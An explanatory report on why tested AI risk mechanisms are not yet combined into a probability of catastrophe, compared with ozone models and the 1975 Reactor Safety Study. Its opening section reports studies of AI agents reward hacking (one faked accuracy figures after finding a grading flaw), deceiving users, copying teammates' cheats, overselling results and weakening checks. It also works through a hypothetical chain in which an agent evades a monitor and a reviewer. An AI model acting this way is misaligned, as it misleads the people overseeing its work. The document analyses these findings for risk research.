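# Why No Model Combines Tested AI Risk Mechanisms into a Prediction of Catastrophe

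## What it takes to turn tested mechanisms into a prediction

Quantitative risk modelling estimates the likelihood and severity of a harmful outcome from knowledge of the processes that lead to it. Nuclear engineers, aircraft makers and insurers rely on it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) divides the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. For advanced AI, both parts exist only in fragments. Experiments have shown that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks, deceive their users and copy one another's misconduct. No accepted model uses such results to calculate the chance of a catastrophe, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists risk analysis and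 prediction among the problems for researchers to work on.

An integrating model calculates the joint effect of separately measured mechanisms on an outcome. A mechanism is a causal process that researchers can test on its own, such as a chemical reaction or an AI model's tendency to cheat on tasks. Atmospheric scientists used such a model when they combined laboratory reaction rates with air movement and radiation to calculate future ozone loss.

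The AI outcome at issue is often loss of control, in which AI systems act outside effective human control and regaining control is very hard or impossible. This remains a hypothesised risk, as ASIS International notes in its summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. The behaviours that might contribute to it are easier to observe.

### Three mechanisms with experimental support

Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks and found that between 0% and 13.9% of runs contained an exploit, depending on the model. In one run, an agent had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. The agent read the script that would check its work, worked out that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented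 accuracy figures.

Deception under goal conflict occurs when an agent misleads its user because honesty would conflict with another of its objectives. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) reports that, across seven models facing conflicting engineering requirements, 49.88% of responses were misleading.

Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

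### How often a mechanism operates outside the test

These experiments show that the behaviours occur, but a forecast also requires knowing how often they occur in ordinary use. Test results are a poor guide to that, because the measured rate depends on the test as much as on the model. GPT-5.5 misled users in only 2.5% of the conflicting-requirements tasks, where the average was 49.88%. Thaman found that models with almost no reward hacking on standard tasks showed more on harder versions.

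The clearest evidence on this point comes from *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which has two versions of each of 1,532 workplace tasks, one neutral and one with added pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between goals. Across nine models, the added condition raised the deception rate by about 42 percentage points on average. On long tasks, Grok 4.5 would have ranked among the safest models by its neutral rate of 3.1%, the second lowest, but its rate under the added condition was 99.6%, the highest of all.

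A model's abilities also differ from its tendencies. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that models that readily deceive when instructed to do not necessarily deceive when they have only an incentive. Some studies also set out to find failures, so the frequencies they report are hard to generalize. When Anthropic published estimates from one of its own searches for failures, it warned that the scenarios often contained details tailored to the models under study.

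Another difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public part of that data, agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions and severely weakened the checks on their work in 1.9%. These figures still need careful interpretation, because a single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks.

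OpenAI has tested its forecasts of how often a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each, and had the unreleased model write a new one. They used the share of bad replies to predict the rate of misbehavior after release, then measured the actual rate. Checking predictions against observations that nobody used to make them is called validation.

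Predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale) across 60 comparisons. But in the largest error for GPT-5.4, one form of reward hacking appeared in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, about 21 times the predicted 1.7. On average, the forecasts for that model were also no better than assuming its rates would match its predecessor's. Forecasting how often a single behaviour appears in individual replies is therefore possible but still unreliable, even with access to a company's own traffic.

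### Why separate rates do not fix the joint result

Suppose that researchers did know every rate. Most accounts of an AI catastrophe require several things to go wrong together, and the usual way to handle this is decomposition: splitting an outcome into steps or factors, estimating each, and recombining the estimates. The rule for recombining steps is the chain rule of probability. For four steps A, B, C and D it reads:

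P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor after the first is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened.

In a hypothetical example, an agent might cheat on a safety-critical task, conceal the cheating, and get past an automated monitor and then a human reviewer. Testers measure each of these four steps separately and find that each happens half the time. The chance that all four happen depends on how the steps are related.

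| Relation between the steps | Calculation | Chance of all four |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | about 6% |
| Each step has an 80% chance if the one before it happened, and 20% if not | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | about 26% |
| The steps always occur together | 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 50% |
| Two of the steps never occur together | one factor is 0 | 0% |

Every row fits the same four measurements. From the separate rates alone, we can conclude only that the answer is between 0% and 50%. Where it falls in that range depends on how the steps are related. Two steps are dependent if the probability of one changes with whether the other has happened. Dependence often comes from a shared cause. For example, an unusually difficult task might make the agent more likely to cheat and also make the cheating harder for a reviewer to spot.

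The experiments already show that agents influence one another, though not always in the same direction. As an illustration using Vaid's figures, if each agent in a team of 16 had a 7% chance of cheating and none influenced the others, about one would cheat. If that cheat entered the shared record as accepted and 94% of the others copied it, about 14 more would cheat. But a model can't use a single fixed rate for how cheating spreads. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents where nothing marked the cheat as accepted and honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose to 30% on the first problem, then every agent followed the rule on the second. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show much more about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts.

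Xu and colleagues found that deception fell when they combined conditions that induce it. With an incentive alone, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of cases. With pressure, conflict and opportunity added, the rate fell to 19.3%, while explicit refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The researchers suggest that the combined inducements made the manipulation obvious. They tested only one model and one order of adding the conditions, but the result shows that adding up the separate effects can predict a change in the wrong direction.

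In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, reward hacking, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They declined to combine the grades into one estimate because "no validated model specifies how they combine". They add that theorists describe these properties as necessary for loss of control, but nobody has established that all of them together would be sufficient. Even a correct probability that a model has all eight would therefore not be the probability of losing control. A prediction would also need to specify how a model's properties lead to events in the world, including how people respond.

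### Filling in the numbers and stating the doubt

The chain rule can account for those connections if someone can estimate them. Touzet and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone misuses it. Laboratory tests mainly help estimate the first, while misuse and harm depend on attackers, targets and defences. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat a capability score as an input to a risk model and object to using it as a measure of risk.

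A benchmark score used this way is a risk indicator, something measurable that modellers use to estimate a quantity in a risk model. Estimating the quantity from the score usually requires judgment, which modellers obtain through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from specialists. In the Delphi method, for instance, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. Such procedures reduce some biases, but they cannot make up for experience that the experts lack.

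The resulting model has two kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values of its quantities, such as whether a monitor misses 30% or 70% of cheats. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model includes the right mechanisms and combines them correctly.

Modellers commonly handle parameter uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, which means running a model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges to see how much the results vary. In the four-step example, if each step has a probability between 30% and 70% and all steps are treated as independent, the results would fall between about 1% and 24%. But if the steps in fact always occur together, at 50% each, the true probability of all four is 50%, far outside that range. More runs would not reveal this structural error, because every run assumes the steps are independent.

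Modellers usually guard against structural mistakes by validating their models, which is hard to do for an unprecedented catastrophe. They can check intermediate quantities, as Williams and colleagues did with misbehaviour rates, but this tests the parts of a model and not whether they are combined correctly.

### Forecasts, probabilities and rankings

How much this matters depends on what the model is for. People who ask for "a prediction" of AI risk may want any of three things, which require different amounts of knowledge.

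A conditional forecast gives the result of a stated course of action, such as how much ozone the atmosphere will lose if emissions continue at a given rate. It can be right even if governments then cut emissions, because it is not a prediction of what they will do. An AI equivalent might give the expected harm if companies widely deployed a particular system with particular safeguards.

To get an unconditional probability of catastrophe, a modeller lists the possible courses of events, estimates the chance of catastrophe under each, weights each estimate by the probability of that course, and adds up the results. The weights depend partly on guesses about competition between companies, future regulation and how quickly people would react to early accidents. Experiments on AI models provide very little evidence about any of these. An unconditional probability is the hardest of the three products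 to produce, and the one people most often ask for in public debate about AI.

Ranking causes or remedies by importance can require less knowledge than estimating a probability. Suppose that one remedy halves the chance of the first step in a chain and another cuts it by a tenth. The first remedy is better whatever the chances of the later steps, as long as neither remedy changes them. But the later steps may depend on how the first is prevented. If agents that can no longer cheat openly learn to conceal their cheating better, later steps could become more likely and the order could reverse.

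### The cases

Seven cases follow, two from outside AI and five from within it. The ozone models come first because they combined separately measured mechanisms into a conditional forecast. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study used the failure rates of components to estimate the odds of nuclear accidents that were too rare to estimate by counting.

The AI cases start from different material. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the argument for an AI catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, and others built networks from those premises. Work on AI-assisted cyberattacks connects capability to harm by using benchmark scores to estimate yearly damage. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies scores for motive, capability and evasion. AI 2027 is a detailed scenario accompanied by a simulation of AI progress, so it tests how far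 a story can substitute for a model. The last case is the risk judgments that people make without calculating a probability, since they have to make decisions about AI systems even when they have no model.

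## How ozone models combined laboratory rates, transport and radiation

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 km above the ground, where it absorbs ultraviolet sunlight that harms living things. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy part of this ozone. Scientists could not run an experiment on the whole atmosphere, so they calculated the loss from processes they could measure separately.

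*The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy* (Johnston, 1981) describes how ozone models work. They take laboratory measurements as input, represent air movement in simplified form, and use observations of the atmosphere as boundary values, the conditions at the edges of the modelled region. For an international assessment in 1985, Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues compared the leading models in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*. They asked each group to use the same reaction rates and scenarios but to keep its own treatment of air movement.

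### The chlorine cycle

Far-ultraviolet sunlight makes ozone by splitting an ordinary oxygen molecule into two atoms, each of which joins another oxygen molecule:

O₂ + light → O + O

O + O₂ → O₃

Light also splits ozone, but the freed oxygen atom usually forms ozone again almost at once. Because oxygen atoms and ozone change into each other quickly, chemists count them together as "odd oxygen". A lasting loss of ozone requires a reaction that turns odd oxygen back into ordinary oxygen.

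CFCs add such a reaction. The two main ones, CFC-11 (CFCl₃) and CFC-12 (CF₂Cl₂), hardly react in the lower atmosphere, so they survive long enough to reach the middle and upper stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees chlorine atoms, which start a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Net effect: O₃ + O → 2 O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can go round again.

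Chemists measure the speed of each reaction in the laboratory and express it as a rate coefficient, k, which depends on temperature and sometimes on pressure. The second reaction runs at the rate k × n(ClO) × n(O), where n(ClO) and n(O) are the concentrations of chlorine monoxide and oxygen atoms. Each turn of the cycle removes one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom, so the cycle destroys odd oxygen at twice that rate.

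Only part of the chlorine is in the cycle at any time. Chlorine atoms react with methane to form hydrogen chloride (HCl), and chlorine monoxide reacts with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Chemists call these reservoirs because they hold chlorine in a form that does not destroy ozone. Hydroxyl (OH), a reactive fragment of the water molecule, releases chlorine from hydrogen chloride. A model of CFCs must therefore include the chemistry of hydrogen, nitrogen and methane as well, and calculate the concentrations of all these gases together.

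### One equation for each gas

A one-dimensional model represents the whole atmosphere as a single column of air with globally averaged conditions. The column consists of layers. In the version at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, they were 1 km thick and reached a height of 56 km, as Isaksen, Eckman and colleagues report in *Theory and Observations*. For every gas in every layer, the model solves a continuity equation, which keeps account of the molecules:

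∂n/∂t = P − L − ∂φ/∂z

The left side is the rate at which the gas's concentration, n, changes. P is the amount of the gas that chemical reactions produce per second, and L is the amount they destroy. The flux, φ, is the number of molecules that cross each square centimetre upwards per second, and z is height. The last term, the divergence of the flux, lowers the concentration when more molecules leave the layer than enter it.

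If reactions in one layer produce 100 units of ozone a day and destroy 90, and 10 more units leave the layer than enter it each day, the amount of ozone stays constant. If added chlorine then raises destruction to 95 units a day, ozone begins to fall by 5 units a day. As the amount falls, reactions destroy less ozone and air carries less away, so the decline slows and ozone settles at a lower level.

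The flux needs a formula of its own:

φ = −K × N × ∂(n/N)/∂z

N is the concentration of air, so n/N is the gas's share of the air. K is the eddy-diffusion coefficient, which measures how strongly turbulence and larger air movements mix the column at each height. The minus sign means a gas moves from where its share is high to where it is low. CFCs enter at the ground and break up high in the stratosphere, so their net movement is upwards.

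K is the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody can measure it in a laboratory, because it represents the combined effect of every kind of air movement. Modellers chose values that made the calculated profiles of long-lived gases match measurements, typically from the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere.

### Sunlight, temperature and emissions

Radiation affects the chemistry by driving photolysis, the splitting of molecules by light. The rate in each layer depends on how much light of each wavelength reaches it, which depends on how much ozone lies above. The models that Isaksen and colleagues describe divide the spectrum into as many as 171 bands, and one recalculates the light every 15 minutes of simulated time.

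Radiation also sets the temperature, which affects the reaction rates. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing ozone cools it, and cooler air slows the reactions that destroy ozone. When the Livermore group included this feedback, the calculated ozone loss at 40 km fell from 63% to 56%.

The final input is a scenario for human activity. Johnston and colleagues considered CFC emissions that stayed constant or grew by 1.5% or 3% a year. They also ran steady-state calculations, in which emissions continue at one rate until the atmosphere stops changing. Their results do not describe any particular date, since CFC concentrations take more than a century to level off.

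A single run combines these parts as follows:

1. The modeller chooses the emissions and a starting atmosphere.
2. The program calculates the sunlight and, in models with temperature feedback, the temperature in each layer.
3. It uses these and the laboratory coefficients to calculate how fast every reaction runs.
4. It calculates the flux of each gas between layers and updates all the concentrations.
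5. It returns to the second step and repeats the cycle for the whole simulated period.
6. The modeller adds up the ozone in all the layers and compares the total with a run without CFCs.

That total is the ozone column, the amount of ozone above a given patch of ground. The forecast is its change in percent:

100 × (column with CFCs − column without CFCs) / column without CFCs

Instruments on the ground can measure the same quantity in Dobson units. A layer of pure ozone 1 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure equals 100 Dobson units.

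The total ozone column can change much less than ozone at a single height. In one Livermore run with a large increase in chlorine, ozone fell by 69% at 40 km and 11% at 30 km but rose by 4% at 20 km. The loss high up let more ultraviolet light through, which made new ozone below. Most ozone lies at the lower heights, so the column fell by only 7.7%, which measurements of the chlorine reactions alone would not have shown.

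The one-dimensional models in the 1985 assessment calculated that CFC emissions held at their 1980 level would eventually reduce ozone by 5% to 7% without temperature feedback and by 6% to 9% with it. The other gases in the scenario mattered almost as much as the CFCs. At a chlorine level of 8 parts per billion, about six times the level in the models' atmosphere without CFCs, the calculated loss was between 3% and 9%. When modellers also doubled methane and carbon dioxide and raised nitrous oxide by 20%, the results ranged from a loss of 5.2% to a gain of 0.2%. The loss was smaller because extra methane moves chlorine into compounds that do not destroy ozone, and extra carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere. Nobody knew how these gases would grow over the next century, and laboratory work could not have settled that question.

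### What a second dimension changed

Two-dimensional models divide the atmosphere by latitude as well as height, typically into bands of about 10 degrees. The continuity equation has an added term for north-south movement, and the model can include the slow circulation in which stratospheric air rises in the tropics and sinks nearer the poles.

This circulation changes where ozone disappears. CFCs deplete ozone by the largest percentage near 40 km. In the tropics the air rises, so the depletion stays high up. At high latitudes the air sinks, especially in winter, and carries depleted air down to where most of the ozone is. Winter sunlight there is too weak for chemistry to replace the lost ozone quickly.

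The US company Atmospheric and Environmental Research ran both one-dimensional and two-dimensional models, so their results can be compared directly. With about 7 parts per billion of added chlorine, the two-dimensional model gave a winter ozone loss of about 4% at the equator and 17% at 56° north. The global average was about 8.5%, almost twice the 4.6% from the one-dimensional model.

The models also disagreed about what would happen if chlorine doubled again. In the one-dimensional model, doubling the chlorine more than tripled the ozone loss, because each added unit did more damage than the last. In the two-dimensional model, the loss grew almost in proportion to the chlorine. The groups used the same laboratory rates throughout, so these differences came from how the models moved the air.

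Isaksen and colleagues later concluded that one-dimensional models, which had produced most of the early forecasts, could not predict even the global average change in ozone. Johnston and colleagues, who used a two-dimensional model, thought that doubts about air movement alone made their results for the ozone column uncertain by at least a factor of two.

### How the Livermore forecast moved

From 1974 the Livermore group recalculated two standard cases about once a year, using the best chemistry of the time. One was steady CFC emissions at the 1974 rate. The other was a large fleet of supersonic airliners flying at 20 km and releasing nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. The table gives the change in the ozone column at steady state.

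| Year of calculation | Steady CFC emissions | Supersonic fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | – | −10% |
| 1975 | −14% | – |
| 1977 | −7% | – |
| 1978 | – | +4% |
| 1979 | −19% | – |
| 1981 | −5% | −7% |
| 1984 | −4% | −12% |
| 1985 | −7% | −11% |

The forecasts given to governments also changed. In 1976, a panel of the US National Research Council estimated an eventual loss of 7.5%. By early 1980, the Council's estimate was 16.5% (Jacobs, 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*), while a British government report expressed doubt that such estimates meant much. A year later, the Livermore result had fallen to 5%.

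The emissions in the standard case stayed the same. The models' predictions changed because chemists remeasured some reaction rates, measured others for the first time, and found that gases missing from earlier versions mattered. Much of the change after 1977 came from revised rates for reactions of hydrogen oxides, the family that includes hydroxyl, and comparatively little came from the chlorine reactions.

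More hydroxyl makes CFCs more destructive to ozone because it releases chlorine from hydrogen chloride. It makes airliner exhaust less destructive because it combines with nitrogen dioxide to form nitric acid, which does not destroy ozone. Whenever a new rate raised the calculated amount of hydroxyl at around 25 km, the forecast ozone loss rose for CFCs and fell for aircraft. Johnston and colleagues therefore called for measurements of hydroxyl between 20 and 30 km, which were the most useful experiment for the chlorine forecast.

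Wrong rates had caused even larger errors before. In 1971 Park and London calculated that nitrogen oxides from a large supersonic fleet would reduce ozone by 1.8%. Johnston noticed that they had used a value 10,000 times too large for a well-known reaction. With the correct value, and a newly published rate for a reaction between hydroxyl and ozone, the same calculation gave a loss of 49%. The newly published rate was wrong too, and later experiments put it roughly 500 times higher than the reported upper limit.

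The ozone column shrank in all six calculations for CFCs, so the direction of the effect stayed the same, whereas the calculated effect of aircraft changed sign twice.

### Random rates and real measurements

Livermore's forecasts changed after chemists corrected the reaction rates, and modellers used Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how much forecasts might still change. In 1985 Stolarski and Douglass ran NASA Goddard's one-dimensional model 329 times. For each run they drew the uncertain inputs, chiefly the reaction rates, at random from ranges that reflected the measurement errors.

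With CFC emissions at the 1985 rate, the average result was a loss of 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, so losses within one standard deviation of the average ranged from less than 1% to almost 12%. The most common outcome was a loss of 2% to 3%, but a long tail of severe cases pulled the average up. A single run with the recommended value, or best estimate, for every rate gave a loss of 5.0%, which is below the average.

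Many of these runs did not match the real atmosphere. A set of rates can lie within the laboratory errors and still imply, for example, far less nitrogen dioxide than balloons and satellites measure. Stolarski and Douglass therefore compared the calculated amounts of nitric oxide, nitrogen dioxide and chlorine monoxide at 25 km with measurements, and kept only the 125 runs that fell within the measured range for all three.

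| Calculation | CFC emissions | Average change in ozone column | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended rates, one run | 1985 rate | −5.0% | – |
| Random rates, 329 runs | 1985 rate | −6.2% | 5.5 points |
| Runs consistent with measured gases, 125 runs | 1980 rate | −3.0% | 2.2 points |

The last two rows use different emission baselines, so they are not an exact before-and-after comparison. The difference is probably small, because by the assessment's figures the two CFCs together carried only about 2% more chlorine into the atmosphere at the 1985 rate than at the 1980 rate. If so, most of the narrowing must come from the screening.

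A separate Livermore study had the same problem. From 100 pairs of runs, the researchers removed two that gave extreme ozone losses, and found that both had much less reactive nitrogen than measurements showed.

Screening works because the rates affect several gases. A rate that is too high distorts both the ozone forecast and the calculated present amount of nitrogen dioxide, which can be checked against measurements. Another method, which varied nine important rates one at a time and then combined the effects, had no systematic way to use such measurements. It gave a range from 4.2% to 14.4% for the heavy-chlorine scenario.

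Johnston and colleagues were hopeful about the screening but saw difficulties. Measurements have errors, and a one-dimensional model does not represent latitude or season, so it is unclear which measurements to compare it with. Screening also could not reveal a reaction that was missing from every run.

Another way to check a model is to run it over the past. Isaksen and colleagues simulated 1955 to 1985, a period for which they had ozone measurements, and looked for "fingerprints", patterns by season, latitude and height that only one cause would produce. They had to include influences besides CFCs, and some of these were poorly known. Estimates of how much nitric oxide a nuclear test produces differed almost fourfold. Data from one satellite implied that the sun's output at the shortest wavelengths in the study varied by 12% over its 11-year cycle, while data from another implied 2%. A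 model with wrong chemistry can still match past measurements if errors in such inputs happen to offset the errors in its chemistry.

### The missing reactions over Antarctica

In 1985 the British scientist Joseph Farman and colleagues reported that the ozone column over Antarctica had shrunk by 5% to 30%, depending on the season, between 1957–73 and 1980–84. One of the best two-dimensional models gave a loss of 2% to 3% there. The report came so late that the 1985 assessment could only recommend paying close attention to it.

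The explanation lay in chemistry that the models left out. Johnston and colleagues had listed several reactions that might matter but that they could not quantify, including this one between the two chlorine reservoirs:

ClONO₂ + HCl → HNO₃ + Cl₂

The reaction is very slow in a gas, but it was fast on the walls of laboratory equipment. The panel thought it might also run on droplets of sulfuric acid in the stratosphere, and asked for experiments. Over Antarctica, cloud particles turned out to provide the surface. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air that becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the reservoirs into molecular chlorine, which sunlight splits into chlorine atoms when it returns in spring. Another cycle, in which two ClO molecules react with each other, then destroys ozone without needing the oxygen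 atoms that are scarce at those heights.

This was a structural error. The model had no cloud reactions, so changing the rates of its other reactions could not produce the hole for the right reason. The standard deviation of 2.2 points reflected only uncertainty in the measured rates of the reactions the model included, so it did not account for the ozone loss over the South Pole.

After further laboratory work and flights into the vortex, modellers added the surface reactions, and their models then produced an ozone hole each southern spring. Present-day chemistry-climate models calculate winds, temperature and chemistry together in three dimensions. Steinbrecht (2026), in *State of the Climate in 2025*, plots measured ozone against the range of results from a group of these models. Ozone declined until the mid-1990s and has recovered slowly since about 2000. Steinbrecht shifts all the data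 to the same average over a reference period, so the comparison tests the models' changes in ozone much more than their absolute amounts.

The original forecasts for steady CFC emissions can no longer be tested, because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut those emissions. Scientists now calculate when ozone will recover, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publish an assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projects that, under current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the 2026 edition is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year. NOAA's introduction to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*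 (2026) lists updates on ozone trends, ozone-destroying gases and the potential effects of deliberately injecting particles into the stratosphere.

Individual years still vary widely around the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

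Recovery also depends on emissions that the treaty does not restrict. Companies may still use ozone-depleting substances as ingredients for other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5% escapes. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) argues that these emissions are holding back recovery. If this is right, a model that used the 0.5% figure would give the wrong recovery date even with perfect chemistry.

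### Six requirements for an integrating model

The ozone calculation worked as well as it did because scientists had six things, each of which did a different job.

1. Measurable state variables. The state of the model is the concentration of each gas and the temperature at each height, and instruments can measure these in the same units. Hydroxyl between 20 and 30 km was a gap, and the forecasts were especially sensitive to it.

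2. Component laws that hold outside the laboratory. A gas reaction runs at the same speed in a flask and in the stratosphere if temperature, pressure and concentrations are the same. An AI agent's rate of deception, by contrast, can change greatly with the wording of a task. Surface reactions were harder to transfer, because a rate on the wall of a flask does not give the rate on a cloud particle.

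3. A rule of combination. The continuity equation adds up production, loss and movement for every gas. It also handles dependence: hydroxyl changes the effect of chlorine because both appear in the same set of equations, so nobody has to estimate their correlation separately. Reactor engineers use another rule, the fault tree, which combines component failures through logic.

4. Specified external inputs. Emissions, sunlight and the growth of other gases come from outside the model. Stating them makes the result a conditional forecast, and lets readers see how much of a disagreement is about chemistry and how much is about what people will do.

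5. An observable output. The ozone column is a physical quantity that stations had measured for decades. Farman's team could contradict the models because both sides were talking about the same thing.

6. Checks against the present-day system. The forecast concerned an atmosphere decades away, but the same equations also give the amounts of nitrogen dioxide and chlorine monoxide today. Stolarski and Douglass could therefore reject bad combinations of rates without waiting for the ozone to disappear.

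The models of 1985 only partly met these requirements. The one-dimensional models represented air movement with a coefficient fitted to observations, which might not hold in a changed atmosphere. This weakness affected the size of the predicted change more than its direction.

The six together also do not guarantee that a model is complete. The two-dimensional models had measurable variables, tested reaction rates and an explicit rule for combining them, but they still underestimated the loss over Antarctica by up to a factor of ten. Scientists discovered the error because they were measuring ozone there anyway. They could correct it within a few years because a reaction on the 1985 list of possible omissions turned out to be one of the main causes.

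## How the 1975 Reactor Safety Study built accident odds from component failures

Ozone modellers could check their work against daily measurements of the atmosphere, but nuclear engineers in the early 1970s had no such check for a meltdown, because no US commercial reactor of the usual water-cooled type had suffered one. They did have records of how often pumps, valves and generators failed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, calculated the odds of a meltdown from such records.

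Earlier estimates of the odds of a reactor accident were guesses. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of a disastrous release at around one in a million per reactor per year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact number. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a full calculation. His team of about 60 people spent three years on it and modelled two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

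Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor needs cooling even when it is shut down. If all cooling fails, the core melts. Rasmussen's team concluded that only a core melt could release large amounts of radioactivity, so it had to find the ways a plant could lose its cooling and add up their odds. The team used logic to combine those odds, instead of the continuity equation used in the ozone models.

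### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with an initiating fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each yes-or-no question about what happens next. The analyst asks whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether the sprays and filters remove radioactivity from the air inside, and whether the containment building holds. These four questions give 16 possible paths. The frequency of each path is the frequency of the broken pipe multiplied by the probability of each answer along it.

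Many of these paths are physically impossible. Without electricity, for example, none of the other systems can run, so the analyst deletes every branch where they do. For Surry, the team began with about 130,000 possible sequences. They used engineering knowledge to cut these to about 650, then dropped sequences that were much less likely than others with similar releases, which left 78. In 51 of the 78, at most one safety system had to fail after the initiating fault.

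A fault tree supplies the probabilities for the branches. It runs backward from a failure, such as "no electric power for the safety systems", to the events that could cause it. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough. An AND gate means that all of them must happen, so the chain rule gives its probability. For an OR gate with two events, A and B, the rule is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

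In the study's example, the safety systems need alternating current to run and direct current for their controls. If each supply fails with probability 0.001, the OR gate gives a combined probability of about 0.002. Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so those two failures meet at an AND gate. The analyst continues down each branch until it ends in something with a known failure rate.

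### Two pumps and a shared cause

Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails 1 time in 100. Cooling is lost only if both fail, which calls for an AND gate. If the failures are independent, the result is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a technician who leaves the valves of both pumps closed after maintenance. The shared cause gets its own branch, and an OR gate joins it to the case in which the pumps fail separately:

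0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011, or about 1 in 900

Each pump is as reliable as before, but the system is about 11 times as likely to fail. Adding a third pump would hardly help if the technician could disable that one too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Rasmussen's team looked for shared causes at every stage. One that mattered involved Surry's auxiliary feedwater system, which removes heat after a shutdown. It failed about 4 times in 100,000 when the plant had power from the grid, but 15 times in 100,000 when it did not, partly because some of its pumps then depended on a diesel generator that served two reactors. The team used the second figure for accidents that begin with a grid failure:

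0.2 grid failures a year × 0.00015 × 0.2 chance that power stays off too long ≈ 0.000006 a year

In this case the team could work out the dependence from the plant's wiring. They had much less information about earthquakes. They assumed that a strong earthquake had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling any one safety system, and that a core melt generally required two to fail. If the failures were independent, the chance of both was 1 in a million. If they always occurred together, it was 1 in 1,000. The team took the geometric mean, about 3 in 100,000, and attached an error factor of 30 in each direction. The choice made little difference to the total because they had estimated that such earthquakes were rare. But it shows that a model can produce a single number even when its builders don't know how dependent the failures are and the possible answers differ by a factor of 1,000.

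### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

Component failure rates came mostly from other industries, since conditions in coal-fired power stations and chemical plants were often similar to those in nuclear plants. Many of the ranges were wide, with the highest plausible rate 10 or 100 times the lowest. The team used Monte Carlo simulation to carry these ranges through the trees. They could compare two of the calculated system failure rates with experience, and both were within about a factor of two of the observed rate.

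The final estimate was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The team thought the true rate was almost certainly no higher than about one per 3,300 reactor-years. Their estimate was 50 times the one-in-a-million figure that people had often quoted for a core melt.

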